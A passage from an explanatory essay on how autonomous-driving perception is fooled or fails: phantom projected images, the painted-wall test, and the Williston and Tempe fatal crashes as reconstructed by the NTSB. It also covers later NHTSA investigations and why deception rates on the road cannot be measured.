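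At 20 frames a second, an image shown for 125 milliseconds appears in two or three frames, and one shown for 0.42 seconds appears in about eight. A rule that an object must persist for half a second would reject both images, but it would also delay the response to every real object. During that half second, the car would travel 5.6 m at 25 mph and 15.6 m at 70 mph. An attacker could also get past the rule by showing the image for longer, though people would then have more time to notice it.

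Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* quotes a prediction that the driver "won't even notice at all". According to Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *Phantom Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, the researchers wrote an algorithm to find the parts of a video least likely to attract attention, and put the false sign there.

An algorithm's estimate of where people look is weaker evidence than asking drivers what they saw. The image appears for long enough to see, since people in the experiments on altered photographs could recognise many animals after 63 milliseconds. A driver who misses a road sign in a billboard advertisement probably wasn't paying attention to it. A driver who notices the sign can also see that it is part of an advertisement, and is unlikely to stop for it.

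The projections onto roads and trees worked at night, when they were bright enough to see. A person who saw a projected pedestrian for a fraction of a second might also brake, so this case is closer to a mistake that people and machines share. But a longer look would probably reveal that the figure is flat and lies on the road surface.

Nassi and colleagues believe the Tesla braked because its designers, to be safe, let it react to a camera detection even when radar and ultrasonic sensors found nothing. If so, the car followed the rule described earlier, under which either sensor can trigger braking. Tesla began removing radar from new cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Cars without those sensors have less information to help them recognize a projection as fake, unless better camera software makes up for the loss.

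GhostBusters, the researchers' proposed check, uses only the camera. Four small networks examine a detected object's reflected light, surroundings, surface and depth, and the system combines their results. A real sign should reflect light like painted metal and stand where signs normally do, while a sign projected onto a tree has bark across its face. The check caught 99.4% of the false objects with no false alarms.

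As with the earlier checks, seeing no false alarms in a test is weak evidence that a product would rarely raise them, unless the test is very large. A false alarm from this check is also more dangerous than most, because it could make the car ignore a real pedestrian.

### The painted wall

In March 2025, Mark Rober, an engineer who makes popular science videos, drove a Tesla Model Y at about 40 mph towards a polystyrene wall with a picture of the road ahead on it. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's basic system for steering and speed control. The Tesla drove through the wall, while a different car, which had lidar, stopped in front of the wall.

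The video shows that the failure can happen, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Critics objected that Rober had not used the more advanced Full Self-Driving system, and that a lidar company had provided the other car. His footage also appeared to show Autopilot switching off just before the impact, but this matters less for judging perception. Stopping from 40 mph takes about 23 m even with hard braking, and the car covers only 9 m in half a second, so if Autopilot was still driving half a second before the impact, it had already failed to brake in time.

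Kyle Paul, another video maker, soon repeated the test using Full Self-Driving. An older Model Y didn't stop for his wall, so he had to brake, but a newer Cybertruck stopped. This answered the objection about Autopilot, but it doesn't show why the two vehicles behaved differently, because they had different computers, cameras and software.

A camera alone can expose such a wall if the software compares frames. Suppose the wall is 60 m away and shows a tree that appears to be 200 m away. After the car moves 15 m closer, a real tree would look 8% larger, but everything on the wall would look 33% larger. At 40 mph, the car covers those 15 m in 0.84 seconds and can stop in the remaining 45 m. The picture can match the real road from only one position, so it fails a check on how the scene expands. A stop sign on a billboard doesn't fail in the same way, because the car expects a stop sign to be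 flat.

### Williston: a trailer across the road

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across a divided highway in front of a Tesla Model S that was using Autopilot. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath it, killing its driver. Neither the car nor the driver had braked. There was no attacker, but the cause first given publicly resembled a disguise that fools both a person and a machine.

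Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against the bright sky, according to Fox 13 Seattle's *Tesla confirms first 'Autopilot' death after Model S slams into tractor trailer*. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted that the radar ignores anything that looks like an overhead road sign, to avoid needless braking, as reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Fatal Tesla Self-Driving Car Crash Reminds Us That Robots Aren't Perfect*. If Tesla was right about the sky, the camera and the driver missed the trailer for the same reason.

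The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, found other causes. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) says there was no record that the car had detected the truck. The car's collision systems were designed to recognise slow or stopped vehicles ahead in the same lane, not traffic crossing the road. An object the camera couldn't classify would trigger automatic emergency braking only if the radar also detected it.

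The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also investigated the crash. The manufacturers it contacted said that, up to the 2016 model year, they had not designed their cars' emergency brakes to handle crossing traffic. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path. The sky may have made detection harder at Williston, but cars could fail to respond to crossing traffic without it. The images that investigators recovered came from an earlier event, so nobody can check what the camera recorded during the crash.

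There is also little evidence that the driver looked at the trailer and failed to recognise it. The NTSB calculated that he could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck and react. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said glare was not a problem. In the 37 minutes that Autopilot was active, the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds and displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel. His last action was to set the cruising speed, almost two minutes before the crash.

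The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. Investigators couldn't establish what the car driver was looking at, and the NTSB acknowledges that having hands off the wheel doesn't prove that a driver isn't watching the road. But his complete lack of reaction over several seconds fits inattention better than a brief difficulty distinguishing the truck from its background.

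The driver's and the car's failures were probably linked by the driver's reliance on the system rather than by the trailer's appearance. Suppose a system misses one hazard in 1,000 and an attentive driver misses one in 100. If the misses were independent, both would miss one hazard in 100,000. But if the driver stops watching half the time because the system usually works, both miss about one in 2,000.

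A consistency check compares detections with each other, so it could not have helped much at Williston, where the car recorded no detection of the truck. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a similar crash at Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, when a Tesla struck a trailer crossing its path. That crash happened at 6:17 a.m., before sunrise, so a white trailer against a brightly lit sky can't explain both crashes.

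### Tempe: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, including a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 m away, but failed to predict where she was going.

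The NTSB reconstructed the system's outputs:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
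| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of its class. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever the system reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement.

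At an ordinary walking pace of 1.3 m per second, she would have moved almost 4 m sideways between the first detection and the first "bicycle" label. That is nearly the width of a lane, far too much to mistake for measurement noise. The car was about 48 m away with 2.6 seconds left, and braking within the system's limits would have stopped it in about 42 m. A correct prediction at that moment could have prevented the collision if the system had acted on it immediately.

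The label changed repeatedly, and an object labelled "vehicle" was crossing the lanes at walking pace, so any of the temporal checks discussed earlier would have had something to flag. But flagging the label would not have been enough, because the system also needed a safe response. It could have kept each object's past positions regardless of its label, since a wrong label doesn't change where an object has been. After the crash, Uber changed the software to do this.

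To use class-based prediction well, the system also needed the right class, but it never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Even for pedestrians, it didn't assume that someone away from a crossing intended to cross. It could predict that they would cross only if it kept detecting them as a pedestrian long enough to measure their speed.

Uber had added a one-second delay before emergency braking because false detections could cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. In this crash, the delay made the outcome worse. The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking while it rechecked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. It didn't warn the operator when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, hard braking could no longer prevent the crash. The system wasn't designed to brake hard just to reduce the impact, a rule Uber also changed later, so it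 began to slow gently.

The operator had looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her distraction by her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety management. The car's original emergency braking system was switched off during tests of Uber's software, so the operator was the only backup. As at Williston, both the person and the machine failed, although the person had not misread the scene.

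### More recent official investigations

Several later investigations involve situations that persist or change over time. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating four crashes that occurred in glare, fog or airborne dust while Tesla's Full Self-Driving was in use. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. These conditions can affect hundreds of successive camera frames, so comparing neighbouring frames may not reveal that part of the scene is missing.

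In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation of Full Self-Driving, covering about 2.9 million cars. Some people had complained that a car drove through a red light, or stopped at one and then moved off before it changed. NHTSA also began investigating Waymo's driverless taxis that month, after one in Atlanta stopped near a school bus and then drove around it while the bus's stop sign was still extended. Waymo recalled its software in December, and in January 2026 the NTSB began investigating similar events in Austin.

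A car that stops and then sets off too soon may have lost track of the signal, or it may have recognised the signal and planned the wrong action. The complaints that led to these investigations don't show which happened, so investigators would need a record like the one from Tempe, which shows both what the system detected and what it decided to do. The cases do show why a car needs to remember different signs for different lengths of time. A roadside stop sign applies until the car has passed it, but a school bus's stop sign applies only while it is extended.

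### Why there is no rate for the road

The number of successful deceptions per million miles is the number of attempts per million miles multiplied by the share that succeed. Product tests can measure only that share, and only for the attacks and conditions the researchers chose. The 6.67% figure can't be converted into a risk per mile because nobody knows how often people put such stickers on signs. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (January 2020) wrote that attacks of this general kind had not yet been seen outside research. There may have been very few, or people may not have recognised them.

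Product tests provide good evidence that a real system has a weakness. The Tesla that stopped for a billboard was running its complete software, including any checks its designers had added. But software updates can remove a weakness or introduce a new one, so a result from 2020 may not apply to the same car today.

Accident reports can explain a failure in much more detail, as the second-by-second record from Tempe did. But they cover a small, unusual sample because investigators choose mainly serious crashes. A car that brakes for a false pedestrian and then drives on may leave no public record. Even after a crash, the evidence can be incomplete. The Williston car had no standard event recorder, and the NTSB had to rely on Tesla to retrieve and interpret the car's data.

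A deliberate deception can also look like an ordinary fault. Nassi and colleagues note that a projection leaves nothing at the scene, so the driver may report only that the car braked for no reason. To estimate how often deception causes such braking, manufacturers could save the sensor data from every episode of unexplained braking over a known number of miles and have independent reviewers examine a random sample. If the reviewers found no deception in 3,000 episodes, the true share caused by deception would probably be below 0.1%. They would still miss any deception that they, too, couldn't recognize in the saved images.
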